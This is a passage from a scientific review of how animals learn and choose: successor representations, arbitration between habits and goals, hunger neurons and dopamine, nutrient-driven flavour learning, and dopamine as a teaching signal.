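In the simulations by Russek and colleagues, changing the parameters never allowed a method to pass one of these tests if it had failed it. "Enough replay" can mean a lot, though, as they allowed 10,000 replayed moves in their version of the problem with the new, better food. They suggest testing for replay by shortening rest periods or giving a distracting task. Either change should interfere with replay but not with a search made at the moment of choice.

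A successor representation also depends on how the animal explored. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, used this to explain latent learning, in which rats that have explored a maze without food later learn more quickly to find food there. In an experiment they cite, by Karn and Munn, rats learned best if their unrewarded trips had ended at the future food location. Rats removed from the maze at arbitrary places benefited less, but still did better than rats that had not explored. In Menezes and colleagues' simulations, agents also learned fastest after trips that ended at the future goal. However, the simulations gave those agents extra replay of staying at the goal, to imitate the rats' confinement there, and this replay may account for part of the advantage. A planner might show a similar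 effect if it had explored the route to the food more thoroughly.

There is some evidence that people have the difficulties expected from a successor representation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test in which people see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped. Either change reverses which starting picture is better, but a successor representation adjusts immediately only to the swapped rewards. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues found that people have trouble when the transitions between pictures change. But a planner could show the same pattern if it learned about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk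 drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

### Letting the more certain system decide

If an animal has both stored values and a map, the two will sometimes favour different actions. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the animal acts on whichever estimate is more certain. In their model, both systems estimate the probability that an action will eventually bring a reward, and track the variance of that estimate, meaning how widely the true value might differ from it. If planning gives an action a value of 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and the stored value is 0.8 with a variance of 0.03, the animal uses 0.2. Uncertainty in this sense is different from risk. A rat that knows a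 lever gives a reward exactly half the time is certain of the lever's value, even though it can't predict the result of each press.

Early in training, planning gives more certain estimates because a single observation of a place improves the estimate for every route through it. Stored values improve more slowly because the rat updates each one using others that are still inaccurate. But Daw and colleagues assume that every step of a search adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds almost none. After long training, stored values therefore become more certain than planning, and the rat relies on them, so it keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

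The simulations also reproduced two exceptions. In these experiments, a rat has to press a lever and then put its head into the food tray. Planning kept control of tray entry, which is one step closer to the food and so needs less search. Planning also kept control of lever pressing when the animal had two actions that earned different foods, because its experience was divided between them and the stored values stayed uncertain. Both results match findings in rats, although Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about tray entry is weaker.

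The model was designed to explain these findings, so new predictions would test it better. For example, unexpected changes in the task should make an animal keep planning for longer, because its past experience becomes outdated. A mentally demanding task should make it rely more on stored values.

In practice, the rule does not save any time, because the animal must carry out the planning search before it can compare the two variances. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, make the related criticism that the model implies equal decision times for habits and goal-directed actions. Some later models use stored values by default and plan only when the expected gain in accuracy is worth the delay. Zhang and colleagues object that these models produce unrealistically sudden switches between very fast and very slow responses.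 They also think there is still too little evidence that the brain contains a separate arbitrator.

### Combining habits and goals

Newer models are designed to work without the arbitrator. Okitsu and Sakai's simulated animal searches a few steps ahead and uses a stored value for everything beyond that point. It can respond at once to a change within the range of its search, but not to one further away. They trained it for between 1 and 40 sessions to press a lever for food, then changed the food's value from 1 to −1. The longer the training, the less this change reduced its pressing, even though its learning rates stayed the same. They suggest that the animal needs only a few sessions to learn what follows each step, while its long-term stored values take much longer to develop and gradually gain influence.

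Zhang and colleagues instead treat a choice as a race between preferences, one for each action, which build up until one reaches a threshold. Habit determines where each preference starts, and current goals determine how fast it grows. Suppose the threshold is 10, and habit starts left at 8 and right at 0. If the rat's goals add 2 per moment to right and nothing to left, right will win after five moments, unless random fluctuations push left over the threshold first. A strong habit therefore produces fast responses and leaves little time for goals to affect the choice. In this model, habits grow with repetition, regardless of reward. The evidence that habits set the starting point is mostly indirect, and comes from people judging which way groups of dots are moving.

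*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) combines the two influences in a weighted average. A simulated robot forms a habitual "intention" from what its camera shows and a goal-directed one that also takes account of its destination. Each intention's weight is 1 divided by its variance. If the habitual intention is 0 with a variance of 1 and the goal-directed one is 10 with a variance of 4, the weights are 1 and 0.25, and the combined intention is 2. The robot can stop planning once the combined intention is precise enough, which avoids some of the wasted search in the 2005 model.

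In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain habits as a compressed summary of past behaviour. They trained one network to earn rewards, with a penalty for behaving differently from a second, simpler network that learned to imitate it. In a navigation task with two signalled goals, the complete agent could reach either one. When the researchers removed the more complex network, the agent went only to the goal that had come up more often. The simpler network had received the goal signal throughout training but had learned to ignore it. Moskovitz and colleagues compare this to people with damage to the front of the brain, who often head for familiar places instead of where they have been told to go.

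The 2005 model, the limited search and the race can all reproduce the loss of sensitivity to devaluation after long training, so we cannot use that finding to decide which is right. Response times and the animal's first choice after a path closes are more informative.

### Awareness and the equations

None of these equations contains a term for conscious experience. They represent reward as a number and uncertainty as a variance. In Han and colleagues' model, an intention is a set of four quantities, each with a variance, although their introduction says that goal-directed behaviour involves "conscious decision-making". A programmer can specify planning completely and run it on a computer without deciding whether the planner is aware of anything.

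This does not show that animals plan without awareness, because the equations also have no term for neurons, which rats certainly need to plan. The equations also take the current worth of each outcome as given, whereas a rat has to find out what a pellet is worth to it now. Paul and colleagues' suggestion that felt emotion provides this information is compatible with all of these models, but so is an unconscious need signal. Deciding between the two requires evidence from animals and people.

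## Experiments on hunger neurons and gut nutrients

The theories above treat hunger as a number. In mice, experimenters can turn part of the brain's hunger signal on and off and see what changes. They work mainly with AgRP neurons, cells at the base of the hypothalamus that become more active when an animal is short of energy. Activating these cells makes a well-fed mouse eat. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work showing that adult mice starve to death within a few days of losing them.

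Most of these experiments use one of two tools. In optogenetics, researchers give chosen cells a light-sensitive protein, then excite or silence them almost instantly with light from an implanted fibre. In chemogenetics, they give the cells a receptor for a particular drug, then inject the drug, which changes the cells' activity for much longer.

### Relief from hunger, or a better meal

Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found that mice avoided activation of their AgRP neurons and came to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. Yet Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, found that mice came to prefer a flavour that followed activation and pressed a lever to switch the cells on.

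These findings suggest different accounts of why food reinforces a hungry animal's actions. On the relief account, which is close to Hull's theory, the animal acts to end high AgRP activity, and the fall in activity strengthens whatever it has just done. On the better-meal account, AgRP activity makes food more rewarding, so the same pellet strengthens an action more when that activity is high.

The normal activity of AgRP neurons complicates both accounts. When a hungry mouse sees or smells food, the activity of these neurons drops within seconds, often before the mouse takes a bite. This timing partly fits the relief account, since the drop could reinforce the actions that led the mouse to the food. But if the signal stops before the meal begins, it is unclear why the mouse goes on to eat, or how the signal could make the meal more rewarding.

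Chen and colleagues used light to stimulate the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then switched off the light and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and a half-hour wait between stimulation and food reduced the effect only modestly. The mice also worked for food. In a task where each pellet required more presses than the last, they pressed the food lever an average of 223 times and an inactive lever 28 times. AgRP activity must therefore cause some change elsewhere in the brain that lasts for tens of minutes after the cells stop firing.

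The researchers then tested whether this lasting change affects what mice learn, using calorie-free strawberry and orange gels. On four days, each mouse received its less preferred gel after half an hour of AgRP stimulation and its preferred gel after a sham session. Its preference then reversed. Relief could still explain this result on its own, because the mouse tasted the gel soon after the stimulation stopped and may have come to like the flavour by associating it with the end of hunger.

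The lever experiment is harder to explain as relief. Each press stimulated the AgRP neurons for five seconds. Mice trained with food in the chamber pressed in bouts and then ate, and they kept pressing in a later test without food. Mice trained without food pressed no more than control mice whose cells did not respond to light. If the end of each stimulation were rewarding in itself, food during training should have made no difference. Mice also failed to press a lever that turned off ongoing stimulation.

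Mice can still learn to eat more in a place where their hunger was relieved. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2023), well-fed mice entered a distinctive enclosure while light was stimulating their AgRP neurons. The light went off after ten minutes, and the mice stayed for another twenty minutes without food. After three such sessions, they ate more sweet cereal in that enclosure, although they were not hungry and received no stimulation during the test. Silencing the neurons of fasted mice in an enclosure without food had a similar effect. Chemogenetic activation, which does not end abruptly, had no such effect, even when the mice had cereal during training. A fall in AgRP activity was therefore enough to change how much the mice later ate, but the researchers did not test whether mice would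 repeat an action that had ended their hunger.

*Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning* describes an earlier experiment on the same kind of learning, which suggested that food reward, rather than hunger, was the main cause. One group of fasted mice visited the enclosure but never received food there. These mice presumably stayed hungry throughout each visit, so the experiment tested the effect of hunger rather than relief from hunger, and it does not conflict with the result from Reed and colleagues.

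*AgRP neuron activity promotes associations between sensory and nutritive signals* reports that stimulating AgRP neurons while mice learned which flavour came with nutrients unexpectedly strengthened the learning. If relief were necessary for learning about flavours, keeping these neurons active during a meal should have weakened that learning. Together with the lever experiment, this result makes the better-meal account more convincing for food, although relief still plays a part in what mice learn about places.

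Thirst may work differently. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst-promoting neurons while water was available, mice licked about 500 times, compared with three times without stimulation. Stimulating the neurons for an hour before the water arrived had no effect. Betley and colleagues found that mice also avoided cues paired with activation of thirst neurons. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* presents later experiments at Stanford as support for drive reduction, at least for thirst. A formula that combines every need into one drive could still describe how much animals eat and drink, even if the brain does not turn every need into behaviour in the same way.

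### How hunger changes the dopamine response to food

In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) traced a route by which AgRP neurons could make a meal more rewarding. They activated these neurons chemogenetically in mice and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens with a fluorescent sensor. Without food present, activation produced no sustained rise in dopamine, though brief bursts became slightly more frequent. The researchers then gave the mice ordinary food, which triggered a much larger dopamine response than it did without AgRP activation.

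Even with their AgRP neurons active, mice had only a modest dopamine response to chocolate-flavoured pellets the first time. The response was much larger once they had eaten the pellets before. Activating the neurons did not increase the response to a plastic tube, and it reduced the response to an injection of cocaine. Hunger therefore seems to amplify a mouse's learned response to a food, rather than its response to anything new or rewarding. In a separate test, silencing AgRP neurons in hungry mice sharply reduced their dopamine response to food.

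Recordings from brain slices suggested how AgRP neurons could have this effect without triggering much dopamine release on their own. Dopamine cells in the midbrain constantly receive small inhibitory signals from other cells. An hour after AgRP activation, these signals arrived an average of 0.62 times a second, compared with 1.32 in control mice, a 53% reduction. The sample was 31 cells from 12 mice, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 73%. Excitatory signals did not change. With less inhibition, dopamine cells may respond more strongly when food appears, even if they do not fire more on their own.

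AgRP neurons have no direct connection to these dopamine cells, so the researchers stimulated six of their main pathways one at a time. Stimulating the pathway to the paraventricular hypothalamus, a nearby region that helps control eating, had by far the largest effect on the dopamine response to food. Stimulating the pathway to the lateral hypothalamus made mice eat more but did not significantly change that response, which shows that eating more and releasing more dopamine can come apart. The proposed route has four steps:

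1. Active AgRP neurons release a chemical called neuropeptide Y in the paraventricular hypothalamus.
2. Neuropeptide Y inhibits a group of cells there that carry its Y1 receptor.
3. Those cells normally excite inhibitory cells in the midbrain, which now become less active.
4. Dopamine cells receive less inhibition, so food triggers a larger release of dopamine.

The evidence for the first two steps is good. Infusing neuropeptide Y into the paraventricular hypothalamus increased both eating and the dopamine response to food, while drugs that imitate two other AgRP signals did not. Silencing the Y1 cells had the same two effects as neuropeptide Y. The third step is a proposal, because nobody has yet shown which midbrain cells the Y1 cells contact.

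The researchers next silenced dopamine cells at different times to find out when mice with active AgRP neurons need dopamine to eat. Silencing the cells for the first five minutes after food arrived reduced how much the mice ate over the whole half hour. Silencing them from minutes ten to fifteen did not, though by then the mice may already have eaten much of what they were going to eat. In a third version, the researchers silenced the cells only when a mouse was within two inches of the food. The mice approached the food as often as before but ate less.

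These tests show that dopamine helps turn an encounter with food into eating. The researchers measured only the meal in progress, not what the mice did on a later day, so the tests do not show that dopamine strengthened any action. The better-meal account requires both effects. Chen and colleagues found evidence of strengthening in their learning experiments but did not measure dopamine.

Bacharach and colleagues argue that their results resolve the conflict between the earlier studies. They suggest that hunger is unpleasant by itself but makes eating much more rewarding. The dopamine results fit the claim about reward. The claim that hunger is unpleasant is less well supported, because researchers have observed only that mice avoid AgRP activation when it brings no food.

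### The same dopamine cells respond to food and water

If AgRP activity reduces inhibition of dopamine cells in general, it is unclear why the effect is limited to food. Perhaps some dopamine cells respond only to food, and AgRP neurons affect only those. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, tested for such cells by training mice with two tones. After one tone, a mouse could get a food pellet by poking its nose into one port. After the other, it could get water from a second port.

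The mice responded to the tones according to need. After a night without food, they earned the reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, the figures were 28% for food and 70% for water. The dopamine cells as a group also responded more strongly to the tone for whatever the mouse lacked.

Most individual cells responded to both the food tone and the water tone (72% of the 84 cells recorded in food-deprived mice and 62% of the 69 recorded in water-deprived mice). Cells that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. When the researchers activated AgRP neurons in mice that were neither hungry nor thirsty, the average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1 on a standardised scale. The response to the water tone did not change significantly.

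The simplest reading of the slice recordings doesn't easily explain this. If a dopamine cell that responds to both tones merely became easier to excite, its responses to both should grow. Mamaligas and colleagues conclude that the selection probably happens before signals reach the dopamine cells, in the inputs that carry information about food, or even in the brain's early processing of sights and sounds. Reduced inhibition could still add to the effect if it acted together with a stronger food signal. The dopamine cells' responses resemble the need-based weighting in *Reward Bases*, except that a single population of cells seems to carry the weighted result.

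### Exploration and the speed of learning

Hunger raises dopamine in some parts of the brain but not in others. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) put a new object in an enclosure that mice already knew. Hungry mice approached the object no more often than well-fed mice, but they stayed longer and spent more of that time with their tails exposed to it, which suggests less caution. Dopamine rose in the tail of the striatum, the back part of the forebrain's main dopamine target, as the mice retreated from the object. This signal faded faster over repeated visits in the hungry mice.

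When the researchers triggered dopamine release there as hungry mice approached the object, the mice spent less time with it. Activating AgRP neurons in well-fed mice increased exploration and reduced the dopamine signal, and silencing them in hungry mice had the opposite effects.

In a learning experiment, a hungry rat that lingers near an unfamiliar lever will bump into it more often and have more chances to discover that pressing it produces food. The rat may therefore learn sooner than a well-fed one, even if each pellet strengthens pressing by the same amount in both.

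AgRP neurons also seem to help mice learn where food is. Wang and colleagues destroyed most of these cells in newborn mice and later trained them in a maze with food in one of two arms. Normal mice learned to enter that arm more often, but mice without the cells did not. On a board with sixteen holes, four of which gave access to food, the two groups checked the wrong holes equally often, but the mice without the cells checked fewer of the right ones. Losing the cells so early might have disrupted other brain development, but that is less likely to explain the results because using light to silence the pathway from AgRP neurons to part of the thalamus caused a similar impairment. The impaired mice may also have remembered the right holes but visited them less because they valued food less.

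In the equations for stored values, hunger could increase either the reward or the learning rate. A larger reward would raise the value that the animal eventually learns, whereas a higher learning rate would bring it to the same value sooner. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Hungry for Knowledge*, found evidence of faster learning in the worm *C. elegans*. Worms normally crawl towards an odour called diacetyl, but become less attracted to it after smelling it for two hours without food. One hour of this training had no effect unless the worms went hungry for an hour first, in which case it worked as well as two hours. Going hungry after training did not help, and an extra hour of hunger before the full two hours did not make the final aversion any stronger.

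In these experiments the worms learned that an odour meant no food, so the hour of hunger beforehand may have changed how bad the lack of food was for them as well as how fast they learned. But hungry worms also learned faster when the odour came with food. The effect depends on octopamine, a chemical related to noradrenaline in mammals. In mice, Zhao and colleagues found that noradrenaline rose after two days without food, that artificially raising it sped up learning about odours as hunger did, and that blocking one type of noradrenaline receptor weakened the effect. Hunger may therefore change both the size of a reward and the rate of learning, through different chemical signals.

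### Learning from nutrients in the stomach

To separate the effects of taste and digestion, researchers deliver nutrients through a tube into the stomach, as McFarland did with water. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, gave mice two flavoured drinks. A pump sent glucose into a mouse's stomach whenever it licked one drink, and the same volume of water whenever it licked the other. After six days, the mice chose between the two flavours.

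In one group of mice, preference for the flavour paired with glucose rose from 35% before training to 81% after it. In another group, the researchers silenced midbrain dopamine cells throughout training, and preference hardly changed, from 48% to 53%. These mice could still learn to avoid a flavour that came before an injection that made them ill. They must therefore have been able to taste and remember the flavours, so their deficit was specific to learning about nutrients.

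Silencing dopamine cells did not make mice eat less of foods whose calorie content they already knew. This seems to conflict with the timed-silencing tests by Bacharach and colleagues, in which mice without normal dopamine activity ate less of a familiar food. One difference is that they drove eating by artificially activating AgRP neurons. The amount of dopamine a mouse needs for a meal may depend on what made it start eating.

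Grove and colleagues then looked for where dopamine acts. Infusing a liquid meal into the stomach released dopamine in the basolateral amygdala, a region that links cues with good and bad outcomes. The release began about 48 seconds after nutrients entered the stomach and lasted for about nine minutes after the infusion ended. It occurred mainly in the front part of the region and was more than three times as large on the left side of the brain as on the right. The infusion released no dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine rose there when mice drank the meal themselves, and it peaked almost as soon as they began.

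Only a minority of dopamine cells carry the nutrient signal. The infusion activated 11% of the midbrain dopamine cells that the researchers recorded, but 61% of a subgroup that sends its fibres mainly to the basolateral amygdala. Many neurons there respond to sweet tastes within seconds and also become slowly more active as nutrients arrive in the gut. Their responses to a calorie-free sweetener shrank over a session, while their responses to sucrose held steady, so the nutrient signal appears to maintain the response to tastes that bring calories. When the researchers silenced these neurons during training, mice did not learn which flavour came with glucose.

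Stimulating the dopamine fibres in this part of the amygdala could replace the nutrients. The mice drank two calorie-free flavours, and 20 seconds after they licked one of them, the researchers activated the fibres with light to imitate the delay of digestion. The mice came to prefer that flavour. The same stimulation produced no preference in the four other regions tested, including the nucleus accumbens.

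Yet mice would not work to stimulate these amygdala fibres when no flavour was involved. This is probably because dopamine there strengthens the effect of a recent taste on the amygdala's neurons, and without a taste there is no effect to strengthen. Stimulating the fibres in the nucleus accumbens had the reverse pattern. It boosted eating and drinking already under way but did not teach a flavour. Dopamine from the same part of the midbrain can therefore reinforce in one place and not in another, so "dopamine reward" is not a single thing.

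There are signs of a similar pathway in people. Grove and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of 13 men who drank a milkshake and found that the later release of dopamine, after drinking, was concentrated in the front of the left basolateral amygdala. Scans of 38 people who drank glucose and then water showed increased activity in the same small area. Because the volunteers drank normally, these scans separate the effects of taste and digestion less cleanly than experiments that deliver nutrients through a tube.

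The gut's responses to sugars do not fit a strict theory of need well. *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats learned only weak flavour preferences from infusions of fructose, and one common strain of mice learned none, although fructose contains as many calories as glucose. Mice did learn a preference from a modified glucose that the body cannot use for energy. The main sensor seems to be SGLT1, an intestinal protein that transports glucose, and mice without it did not learn from either glucose or the modified version. Animals can also learn flavour preferences when they are not short of food. The gut signal therefore predicts benefit, as taste does. It is usually more reliable than taste, but a sugar that activates the sensor without providing energy can still produce a false signal, as saccharin does on the tongue.

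### Can gut signals reinforce any action?

Grove and colleagues regard the link between gut and flavour as hardwired. They cite experiments in which animals learned to lick a flavoured liquid to get nutrients in the stomach but did not learn to press a lever for them. They also cite work in which animals came to prefer a place paired with stomach infusions only if they had something to taste there. On this view, a gut signal changes the value of a flavour, and the flavour then reinforces whatever the animal does to get it.

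Experiments reviewed by Berthoud and colleagues suggest that this view is too narrow. Mice kept licking an empty drinking tube when their licks sent sucrose or glucose into the stomach, but not when they sent fructose. These results might still fit the narrow view, because licking involves the mouth and even a dry tube has a texture. Fernandes and colleagues avoided this problem by having mice press a lever for sucrose delivered to the stomach. Mice with impaired dopamine cells did worse at the task. Cutting the nerve branch that serves the liver and nearby gut reduced pressing but did not eliminate it.

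Glucose that has already left the gut may have effects of its own. When experimenters infused it into the vein that leads to the liver, rats did not develop a preference for a calorie-free flavour paired with the infusion. But similar infusions did produce a preference for a drinking tube on one side of the cage, and they triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. This pattern is nearly the opposite of the amygdala pathway's and suggests that nutrients can reinforce behaviour through more than one route. The findings also qualify the older claim that food delivered into a vein is not rewarding.

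More evidence comes from stimulating the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the gut to the brain. The review *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* describes experiments that used light to activate the nerve's sensory cells serving the upper gut. Stimulating the cells on the right side increased dopamine signalling in the upper striatum, and mice worked for the stimulation and preferred places where they received it. Stimulating the left side had no such effects. According to the meeting report *Neuroimaging and modulation in obesity and diabetes research*, Ivan de Araujo has also shown that mice will work to stimulate the brainstem cells that receive signals from the right vagus.

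These results show that activity in a pathway from the gut can reinforce an arbitrary action. They do not establish whether food normally does so through this pathway, and Olds's electrical stimulation had a similar problem. Light activates many nerve cells at once, immediately after the mouse responds, whereas the signal from nutrients builds up over a minute or so. The delay alone could explain why an animal credits a flavour still in its mouth and not a lever press it finished some time ago. The dopamine results also do not match. In the experiments by Grove and colleagues, stomach infusions released no dopamine in the upper striatum, and cutting either the left or the right vagus reduced the amygdala's response by about half.

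Studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether flavour learning needs the vagus nerve. In several studies that Berthoud and colleagues review, animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the nerve below the diaphragm. But when researchers silenced selected vagal cells in mice, the animals did not develop their usual preference for glucose over an artificial sweetener. Berthoud and colleagues suggest that the nerve may regrow after surgery, some fibres may be missed, or the brain may adapt to such a large loss. These possibilities make the selective experiments more convincing, though another pathway could take over when the nerve is gone.

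In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, Rolls (2021) gives the gut a smaller role. He argues that in monkeys and people, the reward value of food depends on its sight, smell, taste and texture, which the brain combines in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Signals from the gut adjust this value. His main evidence comes from recordings in monkeys that drank glucose solution until they refused more. Orbitofrontal neurons that had responded to the taste of glucose stopped responding to it, but still responded to blackcurrant juice. Neurons at earlier stages of taste processing kept responding to a food after the monkeys had eaten their fill of it.

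If Rolls is right, an infusion of sugar makes a taste more or less rewarding but is not itself a reward. Experiments on rats whose food drains out of the stomach before digestion give this view some support, because the rats keep eating for hours with almost nothing reaching the intestine. But those rats had eaten normally before and could have learned then that the food was nourishing. Stomach infusions can also make an animal strongly prefer a bitter or sour flavour it naturally avoids, so a taste's value can come largely from its past effects in the gut.

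Rolls also holds that rodents process reward quite differently from primates, which limits what experiments on mice can show about people. The lever-pressing result is good evidence that gut nutrients can reinforce behaviour in mice other than through flavour, but weak evidence against Rolls's account of people. Both accounts include the best-supported finding, that nutrients can change the value of a flavour.

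### Bypassing taste does not remove feeling

Infusing sugar through a tube into the stomach bypasses taste, but it does not show that a mouse learns from the infusion unconsciously, because the mouse may feel something when glucose reaches its intestine. The control infusions of water had the same volume as the glucose infusions, so a feeling of fullness from the liquid alone cannot explain the preference, but a sensation produced by glucose itself could. The mice also tasted the flavours in the normal way, so the procedure did not make them unaware of the cue.

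Similarly, switching on AgRP neurons might give a mouse a full experience of hunger, or only the behaviour that goes with it.

People, unlike animals, can report what they feel. Rolls notes that food tastes pleasant to a hungry person and neutral once they have eaten enough of it, which matches the changes in orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys. This links felt pleasantness to reward value, but does not show whether the feeling is needed for learning or simply accompanies it. A more direct test would be to put glucose or water into the stomachs of volunteers who could not tell which they had received, and see whether they came to prefer the flavour paired with glucose. If they did, they would have learned from a nutrient they had not noticed, although they would still have been aware of the flavour.

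## Experiments on dopamine as a teaching signal

Hunger enlarges a mouse's dopamine response to food, but that alone does not show what the response does. It might register how good the food is, push the mouse to eat now, or change what the mouse does next time. Since the late 1990s, the dominant theory has been that dopamine supports learning by signalling reward prediction error, which trains the animal's stored values.

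### Unexpected, expected and missing rewards

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys with the errors in temporal-difference learning. When a drop of juice came without warning, most of the cells fired a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the burst followed the cue instead, and the juice no longer changed the firing. If the juice then failed to come, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

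All of these responses match the formula for reward prediction error. If the juice is worth 1 and delay does not reduce its value, the numbers are:

| Event | Reward received | Value now expected | Value expected before | Error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Cue, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Expected juice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
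| Expected juice missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

When expected juice fails to arrive, nothing reaches the monkey's eyes or tongue, so the dip in firing at that moment must depend on a prediction of when the juice will come. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward during learning*, found that the cells also fired when a reward came at an unexpected time. The cells' response to rewards gradually shrank as the monkeys mastered a task.

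Not all dopamine cells behaved this way. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, put the share that did at 55% to 80%.

Recordings also cannot show that the signal causes learning. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does, using an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that sugar follows a tone, it learns little about a flash that is added to the tone before the same sugar, because the sugar is no surprise. But when the experimenters used optogenetics to stimulate rats' dopamine cells during this kind of training, the rats did learn about the added cue. Other researchers found that briefly silencing dopamine cells mimics the effect of a missing reward.

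Dopamine activity can therefore cause learning that the reward alone would not. But it is unclear whether the error concerns the reward's value or its sensory properties. Changing the sensory properties of the reward can also undo blocking, so an artificial burst might work because it imitates a better reward or merely a different one.

### A dopamine signal for repeating actions

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied dopamine in the tail of the striatum. Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard half a second of overlapping tones. One side port gave water if most of the tones were high, and the other gave water if most were low.

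The mice needed the tail of the striatum for this task. When the researchers destroyed this region before training, mice learned more slowly and never became as accurate as normal mice. Destroying only the dopamine cells that supply it had similar effects, although these mice moved between the ports as quickly as before. Infusing the region with a drug that interferes with changes in the connections between neurons impaired learning during training, but did not affect mice that already knew the task. Silencing the region altogether did impair trained mice, so it seems to help mice both learn the response and carry it out.

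The researchers recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum and in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The ventral signal looked like a reward prediction error. It jumped when water arrived, dipped when there was none, and grew larger at the sound over training. In the tail, water had little effect. Dopamine there rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, even when it was just wandering around an open box.

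The signal shrank as the mice learned, and changes in their speed and turning angle did not explain the decline, so the signal seems to reflect more than turning itself. It was also smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the usual turn produced a larger signal again, although white noise in the open box produced none. Tripling the water or leaving it out did not significantly change the signal.

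This is the pattern expected of an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it. To test whether this signal drives learning, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain while the mouse was at the central port. They did so on trials where the correct response to the sound was a turn towards the opposite side. Over the session, the mice came to choose that side more often. The stimulation did not bias the choice on the trial when it occurred, so it changed what the mice learned rather than simply making them turn.

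Stimulating the tail when the mouse reached a side port had no such effect, and mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received tail stimulation. When free to choose, they came to favour a port that triggered ventral stimulation but were indifferent to one that triggered tail stimulation. However, ventral stimulation at the side port did not measurably change choices in the tone task, which fits poorly with the standard view of the ventral signal.

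Natural variation in dopamine also fits a teaching role. After a larger dopamine response in the tail of the striatum, mice were more likely to repeat their choice, and their next path to the port was more similar to the previous one. These two analyses used only four and six mice.

### How repetition can preserve what reward taught

The update rule resembles the one for stored values, with an action where the reward would be:

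action prediction error = a − A(s)

new A(s) = old A(s) + ε[a − A(s)]

Here a is 1 for the action the mouse takes, A(s) is how strongly the sound s predicts that action, and ε is the learning rate. Suppose a high sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. When the mouse turns left, the error is 0.8 and the strength rises to 0.28. The next time it turns left after that sound, the error is 0.72. The rule has no term for reward, so the strength rises by the same amount whether or not the mouse finds water. If the mouse expected water and found none, a reward prediction error would be negative and would make turning left less attractive.

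A mouse with only this rule would never learn the task. If it guessed on 100 high sounds and turned each way 50 times, both turns would reach a strength of about 0.39, using the learning rate of 0.01 from most of Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations. But if reward had already taught it to turn left 80 times out of 100, left would reach 0.55 and right only 0.18. The rule copies a preference that reward created, and can then maintain it without any record of what the turn is worth.

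In the researchers' simulations, a learner with both kinds of error mastered the task faster than one with reward prediction errors alone. The advantage appeared only after the learner had begun to favour the correct port. Similarly, silencing neurons in the tail had little effect on the mice early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently once they chose correctly on more than about 65% of trials. Control in the simulations also shifted from reward-based learning to repetition without an arbitrator of the kind Daw and colleagues proposed, but only because the researchers made the reward-based preferences fade once rewards were no longer surprising.

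The idea that repetition alone builds habits goes back to Thorndike's law of exercise. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) turned it into a computational model in which an animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has recently done in a situation. The tail of the striatum is now a plausible site for this process. But the experimenters did not test whether the mice would keep turning after the water was made unwanted, so the experiment does not establish that their choices were habits.

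The results also call for caution because the researchers excluded eight mice whose recordings, meant to come from the tail, contained responses to reward. They examined six of the brains and found the fibre outside the tail in all six. Other laboratories have also found no reward response in the tail, but they propose that dopamine there signals threat, since it rises in response to air puffs and loud sounds. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threat in the same mice that showed the action signal, and they suggest that different dopamine cells may carry the two signals. Their stimulation was not aversive, which counts against threat as the explanation for the learning.

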